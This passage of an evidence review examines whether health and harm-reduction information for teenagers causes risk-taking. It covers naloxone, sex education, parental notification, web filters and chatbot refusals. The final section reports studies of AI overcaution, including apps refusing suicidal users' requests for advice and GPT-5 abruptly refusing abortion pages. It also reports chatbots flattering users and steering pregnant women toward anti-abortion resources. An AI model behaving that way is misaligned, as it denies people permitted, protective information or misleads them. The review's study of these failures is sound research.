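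The evidence on risk compensation is more reassuring. In *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues (2022) reviewed seven studies with 2,578 participants. Five measured heroin use, and none found an overall increase. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues followed 189 people in Melbourne who inject drugs, interviewing each about six times on average. After adjusting for changes in housing, income, treatment and similar factors, they estimated that participants injected 0.91 times as often after naloxone training as before. The confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1.20, so an increase of up to a fifth remains possible.

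One trial randomly assigned seven Colorado pharmacies either to offer naloxone with opioid prescriptions or to carry on as usual. Patients offered naloxone knew more about preventing overdoses and did not take more risks, according to a summary by the Better Care Playbook.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in a well-known paper, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*. They compared US states that had widened access to naloxone at different times, and found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts afterwards and no measurable fall in deaths. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, found wrong dates for some of the laws, search data that nobody could trace and invalid statistical tests. Alexeev told Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, that with the errors corrected, the effect on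 emergency admissions was "a very precise zero". This removes much of the evidence that the laws encouraged riskier use, but it does not show that they saved lives.

Naloxone may be a poor test of risk compensation in general, because people with an opioid addiction have reasons to avoid needing it. It can bring on withdrawal, which they dread, and someone who has overdosed usually needs another person to give it. Few would take a larger dose because naloxone was available. Contraception is a harder test, because it makes sex safer without making it unpleasant.

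### Sex education

Comprehensive sex education covers contraception, infections and relationships, and usually presents abstinence as one good choice among several. Abstinence-only programs teach young people to wait to have sex, often until marriage, and cover little about contraception except its failures. If risk compensation were strong, pupils who learned about condoms would start having sex earlier.

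On average, school sex education doesn't encourage sexual risk-taking. *School Based Sex Education and HIV Prevention in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Fonner, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of school programmes, most of them comprehensive. Pupils who took part had about a third lower odds of starting to have sex during the follow-up, and about a third higher odds of using condoms. In a South African trial described in *The impact of implementation of sex education in schools*, 4.8% of pupils taught how to reduce the risk of HIV and other infections reported having sex at follow-up, against 7.2% of the comparison group. The odds of unprotected sex were also about half as high among the pupils who were taught this.

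These are pupils' own reports, and pupils who have just had lessons on condoms may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Infections and pregnancies are harder to misreport, and the results on these measures are much weaker. In 2016 a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, examined eight large trials with about 55,000 young people. Educational programmes on their own had no detectable effect on HIV, herpes, syphilis or pregnancy. The estimated relative risk of pregnancy was 0.99, which is practically no difference.

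Sani, Abraham and colleagues (2016), in *School-based sexual health education interventions to prevent STI/HIV in sub-Saharan Africa*, likewise found more reported condom use but no clear reduction in infections. Many trials did not measure outcomes such as infections or pregnancies. *Interventions to prevent unintended pregnancies among adolescents* could use only five of the 21 trials in one review of school programmes to improve contraceptive use, because only those five had counted unintended pregnancies.

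Sex education does not appear to make teenagers start having sex earlier, and it may delay some of them, but nobody has shown that lessons alone prevent many pregnancies. This may be partly because the comparison pupils in some trials still received ordinary sex education. Pupils may also learn what a condom does but have no easy way to get one.

### The case for abstinence teaching

For an evaluation ordered by the US Congress and published in 2007, researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 young people either to one of four abstinence-only programmes or to no such programme. Four to six years later, about half of each group had never had sex, and those who had were 14.9 years old on average the first time in both groups. The programmes do not seem to have delayed sex as their supporters had hoped. They also do not seem to have caused the harm their critics expected, since the programme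 group was no more likely to have had unprotected sex. *What is best practice in sex and relationship education?* (2017), which drew on 37 systematic reviews covering 224 studies, also found abstinence-only programmes ineffective at changing behaviour.

Some studies favour abstinence teaching. The best known is a 2010 trial by John Jemmott and colleagues among 662 African American pupils aged about 12. Two years after an eight-hour abstinence course, about a third of pupils had had sex, compared with nearly half of those who had taken a general health course. Condom use did not differ between the groups. Unlike most abstinence teaching, the course encouraged pupils to wait until they were ready, not until marriage, and did not disparage condoms. The trial is good evidence that a well-designed course can persuade young adolescents to wait, but it doesn't support withholding the facts about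 contraception from those who don't wait.

*Development of Contextually-relevant Sexuality Education* describes Weed and Ericksen's review of 60 studies of comprehensive programmes in schools. They found that the programmes did not reduce pregnancy or infections, or increase condom use, 12 months after they ended. Several programmes had negative effects, such as earlier sex, while some abstinence programmes produced lasting increases in abstinence. Twelve months is a reasonable standard, because lessons that fade within a term do little good. The Cochrane review's findings on pregnancy and infection are largely the same. But picking out individual successes and failures from dozens of studies can mislead, since a few will look harmful or impressive by chance. The same problem affects a count by Robert Rector, cited in *Nigerian secondary school adolescents’ perspective on abstinence-only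 sexual education*, in which 11 of 15 evaluations favoured abstinence teaching.

A different kind of objection concerns parents' authority. A mother may accept that lessons on contraception do not lead to earlier sex and still believe that she, not the school, should decide when her son learns about contraception and what values he is taught with it. Trials cannot refute this objection, because it is about who should decide. It is stronger for values than for urgent facts, however, because a girl who needs emergency contraception today bears the consequences of not knowing about it, whatever her parents would have preferred.

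Parents can also be good teachers. *Effect of Parent‐Based Sexual Health Education on Parent–Adolescent Communication* (2025) reviewed programmes that work through parents. All three studies that measured age at first sex found that it came later, and three of five found more consistent condom use. The results on first sex varied widely and showed signs of publication bias. Even so, the findings support helping parents talk about sex, which is different from helping them stop others from talking about it.

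### Teaching about consent

Lessons about consent aim to reduce harm that one person does to another, so risk compensation is hardly an issue and the question is whether the lessons work. Dos Santos, Leme and colleagues (2026), in *School-based interventions for sexual education and sexual violence prevention in adolescence*, call comprehensive sexuality education a promising way to prevent violence in schools. "Promising" is a fair description because the evidence is still limited.

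The clearest result comes from older students. In a 2015 trial by Charlene Senn and colleagues at three Canadian universities, 893 first-year women either took a 12-hour course or received brochures. A year later, 5.2% of the women who had taken the course had been raped, compared with 9.8% of those who had received brochures. The course taught women to recognise danger from men they knew, to overcome their reluctance to resist, and to defend themselves. It also covered their own sexual values and desires. The course did much better than the brochures, so the trial supports frank teaching about sex and coercion. It can't show that explaining consent would be enough, or that it would stop a potential attacker.

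### Information without the supplies

Almost none of this research tested the effect of information alone. Needle exchanges provide needles, and naloxone training comes with naloxone, which a chatbot can explain but can't supply. *Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs* reports that Dutch programmes also offered help with housing, sexual counselling and medical care, which makes it hard to say what caused the fall in infections. School courses have teachers and classmates, and usually take many hours.

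The finding that people did not take more risks probably applies to information alone more than the findings of benefit do. Risk compensation depends on feeling protected, and a person who has only read about naloxone has less reason to feel protected than one who has it at home. Two of Packham's three explanations for the rise in deaths, free supplies and a place to meet other users, also don't apply when only information is offered.

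People at a needle exchange already inject drugs, but a chatbot also gets questions from people who have never tried them. The sex education trials are a better guide for that group, because many of the pupils had never had sex, and the lessons did not lead them to start sooner. It is less certain that the same holds for drugs.

The benefit of information alone is also uncertain. Twelve of the reviews that Tonin and colleagues examined covered counselling and education for people who inject drugs. One combined 37 randomised trials and found no significant effect on needle sharing, whereas needle exchanges roughly halve it. Another, of 24 trials, found a clear reduction in sharing. A third found little difference between long courses of counselling and standard education, which is encouraging for anyone who can offer only standard education. All of these programmes involved more contact than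 a single reply.

The closest match to a chatbot is an interactive guide for people who take prescribed opioids for pain, which gives each person feedback on their own risks. In *The Opioid Safety Toolkit*, Nielsen, Fox and colleagues compared it with other material in a randomised trial. People who used the guide knew more about naloxone and were more likely to report having asked for it. The trial did not measure overdoses, and the researchers add that pharmacies need to become more involved in supplying naloxone. Someone who learns from a chatbot that they need naloxone or emergency contraception would also still have to find a pharmacy that will provide it.

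## Where do teenagers look for health information, and what did earlier filters do to it?

Teenagers looked for health information online long before they had chatbots. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002) cites a survey in which more than 70% of Americans aged 15 to 17 had done so. About 40% had searched for a sexual health topic such as birth control or HIV, a quarter for problems with drugs or alcohol, 17% for depression and 11% for sexual assault.

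Caroline Richardson, the family doctor who led the study, says in KHN's *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says* that many teenagers don't take sexual questions to a doctor because they are embarrassed or worry that the doctor won't keep the conversation private.

Some teenagers also have no adult they feel able to ask. For *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families about media, asked teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content whom they could talk to if it disturbed them. 42% would have been comfortable talking to a parent and 13% to a school counsellor or teacher, while 19% would have talked to nobody. The share who could have talked to a parent was 57% among those aged 13 and 14 but 33% among those aged 15 to 17, when more teenagers are having sex. AI-generated sexual content is a narrower and stranger subject than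 contraception, so teenagers may find it easier to ask adults ordinary health questions.

Most children would still rather ask an adult than a chatbot about their health or body. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Bodies, Bots, and the Talks Kids Need* describes another 2026 survey by the same non-profit, in which 73% of children preferred an adult, but only half of those who used AI every day did. Daily use may have changed their preference, or children with fewer adults to ask may use AI more.

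### If parents were told

Most research on teenagers' fear that their parents will find out has been done in sexual health clinics. *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002) reports a spring 1999 survey of 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. The survey asked what the girls would do if their parents were told that they wanted prescribed contraceptives. In response, 59% said they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections.

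The 59% includes girls who would keep coming to the clinic but delay a test. *Researchers Estimate Public Costs Associated with Restricting Teens’ Access*, published by SIECUS, a group that promotes sex education, cites studies in which up to 47% of girls would stop using all reproductive health care, but only 1% to 4% would stop having sex.

In the Wisconsin survey, 11% of girls would have stopped or delayed tests or treatment for infections, although the questionnaire made clear that parents would be told only about contraceptives. Teenagers may not trust a promise of privacy that has exceptions. *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004) describes a small study in which 62% of high school students still believed that a doctor would tell parents about a sexually transmitted infection after researchers had read them such a promise. A chatbot that alerts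 parents only to signs of self-harm might similarly discourage a girl from asking about a missed pill, though this is an inference from evidence about clinics.

Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, but Jones and Boonstra also found two places where the rules had changed. McHenry County in Illinois began requiring parental consent for prescription contraception at its only public health clinic in April 1998. Over the next two years, the share of births that were to women under 19 rose there and fell in similar counties nearby. Connecticut loosened its rules in October 1992, when it let minors consent to their own HIV tests. Within a year, tests of adolescents had increased by 104% and their visits to testing sites by 44%, while testing fell among people aged 18 to 22. Evidence from one county and one state can't rule out other causes, but both changes were in the direction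 expected from the survey answers.

About 60% of girls in a survey of 1,526 clinic patients under 18 said their parents already knew about their visits, according to the medical news site MDedge. Jones and Boonstra also report that, in surveys from the late 1970s, 9% to 18% of girls would have kept using the clinic under a notification rule even though their parents did not yet know. A rule might therefore start some useful conversations, but one study that followed girls for 15 months found no sign that a mother's involvement led to more consistent use of contraception.

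More recent national figures show that the fear persists, at least among teenagers who have had sexual contact. Leichliter, Copen and Dittus (2017), in *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services*, found that 22.6% of those aged 15 to 17 would not seek sexual or reproductive care because their parents might find out. Among women and girls up to 25, 17.1% of those with this worry had taken a chlamydia test in the past year, compared with 38.7% of those without it. Among girls aged 15 to 17, 34.0% of those who had spent time alone with a health worker had taken the test, compared with 14.9% of those who had not. The survey can't show that privacy caused this difference, because girls who wanted a test may have asked to be seen alone. Among males, the differences in testing were small enough to be due to chance.

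Privacy can matter even more to lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBTQ) teenagers, because a question about their health may reveal something they have not told their family. A youth services manager interviewed for *Barriers to sexual and reproductive care* recalled that people who contacted the service about HIV testing first asked, "Do my parents have to know?" *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* cites research suggesting that LGBTQ adolescents rely especially heavily on the internet for information about health and relationships. Schools often don't provide this information, since many sex education courses assume that all pupils are heterosexual.

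### What students ask

In *What’s Something You’ve Heard About Sex, But Are Unsure If It’s True?*, Rutgers University psychologists Wetzel and Sanchez (2024) analysed 1,335 anonymous written replies to the title question. Planned Parenthood educators in New York State had asked it in sessions held in 2019 and early 2020, mostly in schools. The replies came from people aged 10 to 21, three-quarters of whom were 15 to 17. The table gives some of the 16 categories of reply, and one reply could fall into several.

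| Topic | Share of replies | What students wanted to know, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Condoms | 18.1% | Whether they always work, and whether wearing two is less safe |
| Pain | 12.9% | Whether sex hurts, especially the first time |
| Pregnancy | 12.8% | Whether it can happen during a period |
| Sexually transmitted infections | 12.4% | How they spread and which ones doctors can cure |
| Other birth control | 11.0% | Whether skipping a day matters, and what it costs |
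| Withdrawal | 7.6% | Whether it prevents pregnancy |
| Consent | 2.5% | What the legal age is |
| LGBTQ topics | 1.3% | Whether sex with someone of the same sex is more dangerous |

About 62% of the replies concerned pregnancy, infections or ways to prevent them. Most of this is protective health information, and some students badly needed it. One had heard that kissing could lead to a baby. Others thought infections were incurable, a belief that could discourage someone from getting tested. One student asked whether someone could have an abortion without their parents knowing.

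Girls wrote more often about pain and boys about pleasure. Wetzel and Sanchez argue that courses built around avoiding danger leave out much of what young people are unsure about. For example, many sexually active teenagers use withdrawal, but lessons often just tell them not to. A useful answer would explain how it compares with other contraceptive methods.

The form probably influenced the replies. Students filled it in at the start of a sex education session, and it asked for rumours, which favours factual questions. Sexual assault was not among the 49 detailed topics that Wetzel and Sanchez identified, although one in nine teenagers in the survey that Richardson and colleagues cited had searched for information about it. The share of LGBTQ questions may also have been small partly because students were reluctant to write them down in a classroom. People may ask a chatbot questions they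 would not hand to a teacher, even anonymously.

### How many now ask a chatbot

The first nationally representative US estimate of how many young people ask AI for mental health advice came from a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. HealthDay's *13 Percent of US Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* (2025) reports that 13.1% of them, and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* dates the survey to February and March 2025.

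McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar survey of 1,009 people that November. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, they put the share using AI chatbots for mental health at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people. That is close to the 19.8% who said they had received counselling from a mental health professional, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

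The share of young people who sought advice from a chatbot at least monthly does not seem to have grown. About 8.6% of all respondents did so in the first survey (65.5% of users), and about 8.2% in the second (42.8% of users). If the two surveys are comparable, all the growth in use came from young people who sought advice less often.

McBain and colleagues also found that 63.3% of users had told nobody about their use. Young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely to use a chatbot, so for many the chatbot adds to professional care. About 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. These ratings may be weak evidence of its quality, since RAND notes that chatbots tend to flatter their users.

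Unlike these surveys, Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) asked about sex. Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 US children aged 9 to 17 in late 2025, and 67% had used an AI chatbot or companion. Among those users, 26% had looked for information or advice about puberty or sexual health, and 31% had asked for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them. Thorn reports that 18% of all the children surveyed had asked about sexual health.

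Thorn recruited children through their parents, who had to consent, so its survey may have missed some of those with the strictest homes and the most reason to ask AI. Broader questions produce higher figures. In a Common Sense Media survey described by Spark & Stitch Institute, 57% of children who used AI had asked it about their health or body, which could include acne or a sports injury. Common Sense Media (2026) reports that 86% of the 1,204 children surveyed used AI, so about half of those surveyed had asked such a question.

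Fewer younger teenagers use chatbots for emotional support than the RAND figures might suggest. Pew Research Center found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, while 57% had used them to search for information. Chatbot filters therefore affect many teenagers who look things up with chatbots, as earlier teenagers did on the web.

### What the web filters blocked

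In 2000 the US Congress required schools and libraries that take certain federal funds to install software that blocks pornography. Richardson and colleagues wanted to know how much health information the software also blocked.

The researchers imitated a teenager's searches, running 24 on health topics and six for pornography. They sorted the 3,987 results by hand into 2,467 pages of health information, 516 of pornography and 1,004 of neither. They also compiled a list of 586 leading health sites for teenagers. They then tested six products common in schools and libraries, and one made for home computers, at two or three levels of strictness.

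| Setting | Health information blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Middle | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Suppose a pupil's searches turn up 1,000 pages of health information and 1,000 of pornography. The least restrictive setting blocks 14 of the health pages and lets 130 of the pornographic ones through. The middle setting blocks another 36 health pages and stops 30 more pornographic ones, which a cautious school might accept. The strictest setting blocks 190 health pages beyond that and stops only ten more pornographic ones. Someone looking for health information would come across far less pornography than this, so tightening the filter would block even more health pages for each pornographic page it stopped.

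The averages also cover subjects such as diabetes and cancer, which share few words with pornography. Filters blocked sexual topics much more often. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reports that even the least restrictive setting blocked about one in ten non-pornographic results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". The middle setting blocked between 20% and 27%, depending on the search. A school that chose the middle setting expecting it to block one health page in twenty would have blocked at least one in five on the subjects that pupils are most embarrassed to ask about.

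Some of the blocked pages came from government health agencies. The magazine Government Technology reported that some products, at their strictest settings, blocked a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fact page on genital herpes and a federal guide to birth control. One company's software blocked a herpes fact sheet from the National Institutes of Health even at its loosest setting.

KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a summary of the study by the foundation that funded it, concludes that filters could block pornography without seriously obstructing health searches, as long as schools avoided the strictest settings. A pupil who finds one result in ten blocked can usually open another. The researchers counted blocked pages and did not measure how many people failed to find an answer. However, in a separate survey described by PBS NewsHour, nearly half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked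 for health information online said that a filter had blocked them from a site that was not pornographic.

A filter's setting affected how many health pages it blocked more than the choice of product did. At the loosest setting, products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health pages, while the average rose from 1.4% at that setting to 24% at the strictest. Paul Resnick, one of the researchers, therefore wanted schools and libraries to choose their settings through a "public and open process".

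The choice of what to block was often left to a technician or a default setting. In Sex, Etc.'s *How Internet Filters Block Sexuality Info From Teens* (2013), a 17-year-old interviewed the principal of their New Jersey school, who explained that the software blocked broad categories by default and that staff would unblock a site if a teacher asked. That helps with a biology lesson, but a boy who wants to know where to get an HIV test would first have to tell a teacher, which he may have gone online to avoid. A pupil in Florida said his school blocked everything on sexual health and LGBTQ people. The article argues against such filters and relies on a handful of teenagers, so it can't show how common this was.

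Today's filters can assess a whole sentence, while many older ones reacted to an address or a keyword, so the percentages from 2002 don't apply to them. But developers still have to decide how strict a filter should be, and the study gives them a reason to measure how much health information each stricter setting would block before they adopt it.

### Filters at home

A filter that blocks 87% of pornographic pages may still let far more than 13% of teenagers see one. If a teenager comes across ten such pages, and the filter has an 87% chance of catching each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 75%. Many teenagers also have a phone, or a friend with one, that the filter does not cover.

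Przybylski and Nash examined whether home filters made a difference. They first used 2010 data on 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16 in the European Union and Turkey. In homes without a filter, 23% of children had seen sexual images or video online in the past year, compared with 16% of children in homes with one. On these figures, about 15 households would have to use a filter to keep one child from seeing such material. They had decided that fewer than ten would count as a worthwhile effect.

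They then surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents, having published their analysis plan in advance. This time, about 39% of the teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their parents used a filter. Teenagers in homes with filters were more likely to have seen violent pornography (14%, compared with 7% in homes without them).

The survey can't show whether filters lead teenagers to violent pornography, because it was taken at a single point in time and parents may have installed a filter after finding out what their child was watching. The same problem could also hide a real benefit, if the families who use filters are those whose children would otherwise see the most. The survey also asked whether teenagers had seen such material at all, not how often, so a filter that cut exposure from fifty times to five would appear to have had no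 effect. Przybylski and Nash call for randomised trials, which would deal with the problem of which families choose to use filters.

Their results still weaken the usual justification for strict filtering, which is that keeping children away from pornography is worth losing some health information. It is well documented that strict settings block health information, but in ordinary homes the protection filters give against pornography is small or hard to detect.

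### Moderation and age checks

Teenagers now also meet filters inside social media apps. Sex educators have long complained that Instagram, Facebook and TikTok remove or hide posts about contraception and sexual anatomy under rules aimed at pornography. Many users avoid words they think will trigger moderation, writing "unalive", for example, when they mean suicide. Clinics and charities tend to use the ordinary words, so moderation based on vocabulary may hold back their posts more than those of people who have learned the code words. A worried teenager who doesn't know the code words could also miss helpful posts.

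A 2023 analysis cited by Spark & Stitch Institute found that YouTube influencers were likely to share unhelpful or inaccurate information about birth control.

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required online services to keep children away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. When Reddit introduced age checks to comply, users complained that the checks also covered some support forums, including one for survivors of sexual assault. These complaints suggest that a site can misclassify a support forum as harmful content, but they don't show how often this happens or how many teenagers lost access.

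Age limits have not kept many children off apps and websites so far. In Thorn's US survey, 47% of children had used one before they were old enough under its rules, most of them by giving a false age. Among LGBTQ children the figure was 60%, though only 80 took part. Checks that require proof of age should be harder to evade. If some children still get past them, the support forums will lose mainly the teenagers who follow the rules.

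### Where blocked teenagers go next

Critics of filters often assume that a teenager who can't find out about sex from a health site will learn about it from pornography. The fear is reasonable, since 74% of the 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the Common Sense Media survey had seen pornography online, and 43% had looked for it on purpose. LGBTQ teenagers were more likely than others to have looked for it (52% against 41%), which would make sense if they had fewer other places to learn about sex.

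But teenagers have other reasons to watch pornography, and the survey had no question about whether any of them had first looked for health information and failed to find it. Przybylski and Nash's results suggest that teenagers whose parents use filters can still access pornography, but not that these teenagers use it as a replacement for anything.

The evidence on friends and online communities has the same weakness. Among teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 48% would have felt comfortable talking to close friends if it disturbed them, 20% to online friends or communities and 10% to a chatbot. These figures show only whom teenagers trust with one kind of problem. A teenager might have gone to a friend first anyway, and the friend may know no more about emergency contraception than the teenager does.

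The clinics provide better evidence of substitution, because researchers asked girls there what they would do instead. In the 2001 survey that Jones and Boonstra describe, at least a third of the girls who would have stopped using the clinic said they would turn to condoms or withdrawal, and 14% of girls said they would have unprotected sex. The births in McHenry County suggest that some girls did the same when the rule was in force. But these girls had lost access to prescription contraceptives, whereas a blocked web page takes away only information, which is easier to find elsewhere.

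Some teenagers may stop looking. Richardson told the Associated Press, as PBS NewsHour reported, that it was "not clear that everybody will find the information some other way". She was most worried about people who had no internet at home and depended on computers in schools and libraries, because they were also at highest risk of some of the illnesses they might want to look up. Phones have since given many of them another way to search, but a teenager who gives up after one refusal won't show up in a survey of pornography or chatbot use. To find these teenagers, researchers would have to follow people from the blocked search onwards, or compare what pupils know and do before and after a school changes its filter settings.

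## How often do AI models refuse these questions, and why?

Researchers' counts suggest that recent chatbots answer nearly all plainly worded, low-risk questions about suicide. Some models still refuse to help people who say they are suicidal, and there is little evidence on sexual health questions. Chatbot refusals are harder to count than a web filter's mistakes, because a filter either blocks a page or lets it through, while many chatbot replies fall between an answer and a refusal.

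### Thirty questions about suicide

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in March 2026. They sent each question to each model 100 times through its consumer app and 100 times through its developer interface, which other firms use to build products on the model, and collected 30,000 replies in total.

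Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. A reply counted as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. Refusals, changes of subject and generic safety messages did not count. An AI classifier sorted the replies, and its labels matched those of human raters on 96% of a sample of 300.

| Clinicians' risk rating | Number of questions | Direct answers, apps | Direct answers, developer interfaces |
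|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Low | 5 | 98.0% | 99.96% |
| Medium | 10 | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| High | 5 | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high | 6 | 4.6% | 24.8% |

The first two rows matter most for over-refusal because they cover the questions a model has least reason to decline. The models failed to answer these questions directly in only 68 of 4,500 attempts, and 61 of those failures were Grok's. All five models answered every time when asked what to do about a friend who might be suicidal and what commonly precedes a suicide.

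That is good news for the worried friend, but it rests on just nine questions, only three of which asked for protective health information. Most of the others asked about statistics. All nine were short, in English and the first message of a conversation. Someone frightened for a friend may write three rambling paragraphs that mention pills, a break-up and a previous attempt, and the study can't show how the models would respond to that.

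Some of the medium-risk questions asked about methods, but two asked for advice for a person having suicidal thoughts, and in one of those the person was asking for themselves. All five models answered that question at least 97% of the time through the developer interface. In the apps, Claude answered it every time, ChatGPT 95% of the time, Gemini 91% and Llama 90%, while Grok never answered it. The same Grok model answered every time through the developer interface, so the cause was probably something that xAI, Grok's developer, had added to the app.

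| Model | All questions, app | All questions, developer interface | Low-risk and very-low-risk questions, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Claude | 68.8% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Gemini | 76.7% | 71.0% | 99.8% |
| Grok | 47.3% | 81.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama | 55.5% | 80.0% | 99.4% |

The gap between apps and developer interfaces seems to conflict with Transluce's finding that consumer chatbots were not generally safer than the versions sold to developers. But Transluce simulated whole conversations and compared only products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the newer figures, Grok and Llama have the largest gaps, ChatGPT's is small, and Gemini's is in the opposite direction.

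Claude's result is harder to reconcile with Transluce's, since Claude's app was 19 percentage points less direct. Most of that difference came from questions about methods, where extra caution is appropriate and does no harm to people seeking protective information. Grok's app, however, was also more cautious with people asking for advice.

These rates describe one week in March. Companies update their apps without notice, so the rates may have changed since.

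Models from 2024 responded differently to the same 30 questions. Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation, and colleagues put the questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a study published in August 2025. ChatGPT and Claude gave direct answers to very-low-risk questions, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). Gemini often withheld even basic statistics, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. In March 2026, Gemini's app answered that question 100 times out of 100. The Gemini model in the study has been retired, so its refusals are no longer evidence that Gemini over-refuses questions about suicide statistics.

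### Why a direct answer may not be a good one

Directly answering the riskiest questions is usually a failure. In the 2025 study, all three chatbots refused every very-high-risk question, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*. But The Standard reported that ChatGPT consistently answered some slightly less direct questions that McBain thought it should have treated as red flags. In the newer study, models accessed through developer interfaces directly answered about a quarter of very-high-risk questions.

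Replies classed as "direct" can also offer very little. In Cantor and colleagues' examples for the person with suicidal thoughts, a reply that lists crisis lines and urges the person to talk to someone counts as direct, while one that declines to help and then points to a website of support services does not. The first reply is kinder but still close to a referral-only response, so some of the chatbots that scored 100% on this question may have sent little more than a phone number.

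*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers that tested what chatbots do once they engage. The chatbots were generally good at empathy and support, and overtly harmful replies were rare under ordinary conditions. But the replies were often generic, and people often had to send several messages before a chatbot mentioned crisis services or professional help. Chatbots did worst when the signs of risk were moderate or ambiguous. None volunteered the advice to keep dangerous things out of the person's reach. This is the advice the parent of a suicidal teenager most needs, and a parent who didn't know to ask for it would not have received it.

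The same problem affects answers about sex. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) collected about 14,000 questions in Nepali from 9,035 people across Nepal. Sexual health experts judged only 35.1% of the replies "proper", meaning accurate, adequate and free of major problems with usability or safety. This standard was strict enough that a reply could fail for being too long or for recommending a contraceptive not sold in Nepal. The replies came from GPT-3.5, and people asked the questions between October 2023 and February 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about today's models in English. It does show that a model can answer far more questions than it answers well.

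Wrong answers about abortion can be especially harmful because the right answer depends on how far along a pregnancy is and where the person lives. Salon (2026) describes a study in which healthcare providers and researchers found only 65% of GPT-3.5's replies about abortion acceptable. It also reports a July 2026 investigation by openDemocracy, which found chatbots nudging pregnant women towards anti-abortion resources. Such replies may leave a woman worse informed than a refusal would.

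### Borderline health questions

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure over-refusal on prompts that are harder for models than plain questions. They tested 30 models on seven subjects, including self-harm and drug abuse, using 31,920 prompts that they describe as benign but likely to trigger a refusal.

On the thousand hardest prompts, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B refused 81%, GPT-5 67%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 47%. Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. The ranking varied by subject. On self-harm, GPT-5 refused 77% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.1 37%, although the percentages imply that only 71 of the thousand prompts were about self-harm.

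To choose the thousand prompts behind the 80% figure, the researchers ran the 30 models and put a prompt in the hardest set if at least ten of them refused it. The average refusal rate in that set therefore had to be at least a third, however good the models were. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it is not the share of health questions that a chatbot is likely to decline.

It is also unclear whether the prompts are benign. The researchers began with 2,306 harmful requests from existing safety tests. They had another AI model rewrite these into nearly 40,000 new versions, then kept each version that at least four of seven AI moderators judged harmless. But they told the model to keep the original intention, so some of the remaining prompts may be harmful requests in politer language that the moderators misjudged.

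At least some of the supposed over-refusals are probably correct refusals, though nobody has counted how many. Human reviewers checked only whether a sample of the original harmful requests was in the right category, so their review did not settle which refusals were correct. One of the published examples asks, in ornate language, for a way to present skin images so that they support a false story about a mole. Fifteen models refused it, and they may well have been right. The AI judge that later scored the replies could also label a prompt's intention as malicious, and the results include prompts with that label.

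The benchmark results still suggest that refusing less does not always mean helping more. Meditron-7B, a small medical model, refused only 7% of the hardest prompts but gave useful answers to fewer than 10%. Qwen-Max refused almost none of the hardest prompts and gave useful answers to about 70%, but it was also less likely than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models to refuse the original harmful requests.

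### Refusals that come and go

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that tracks how models' refusals change over time, which a single test can't show. Every two weeks, it asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records which pages they decline. In September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

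Refusals on abortion rose suddenly, which the averages do not show. In the week of 2 September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate in this category rose from zero to 20%. It began refusing the pages "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the reasons given included "potentially dangerous procedural details". GPT-4.1's refusal rate in the same category reached 30% about a week later.

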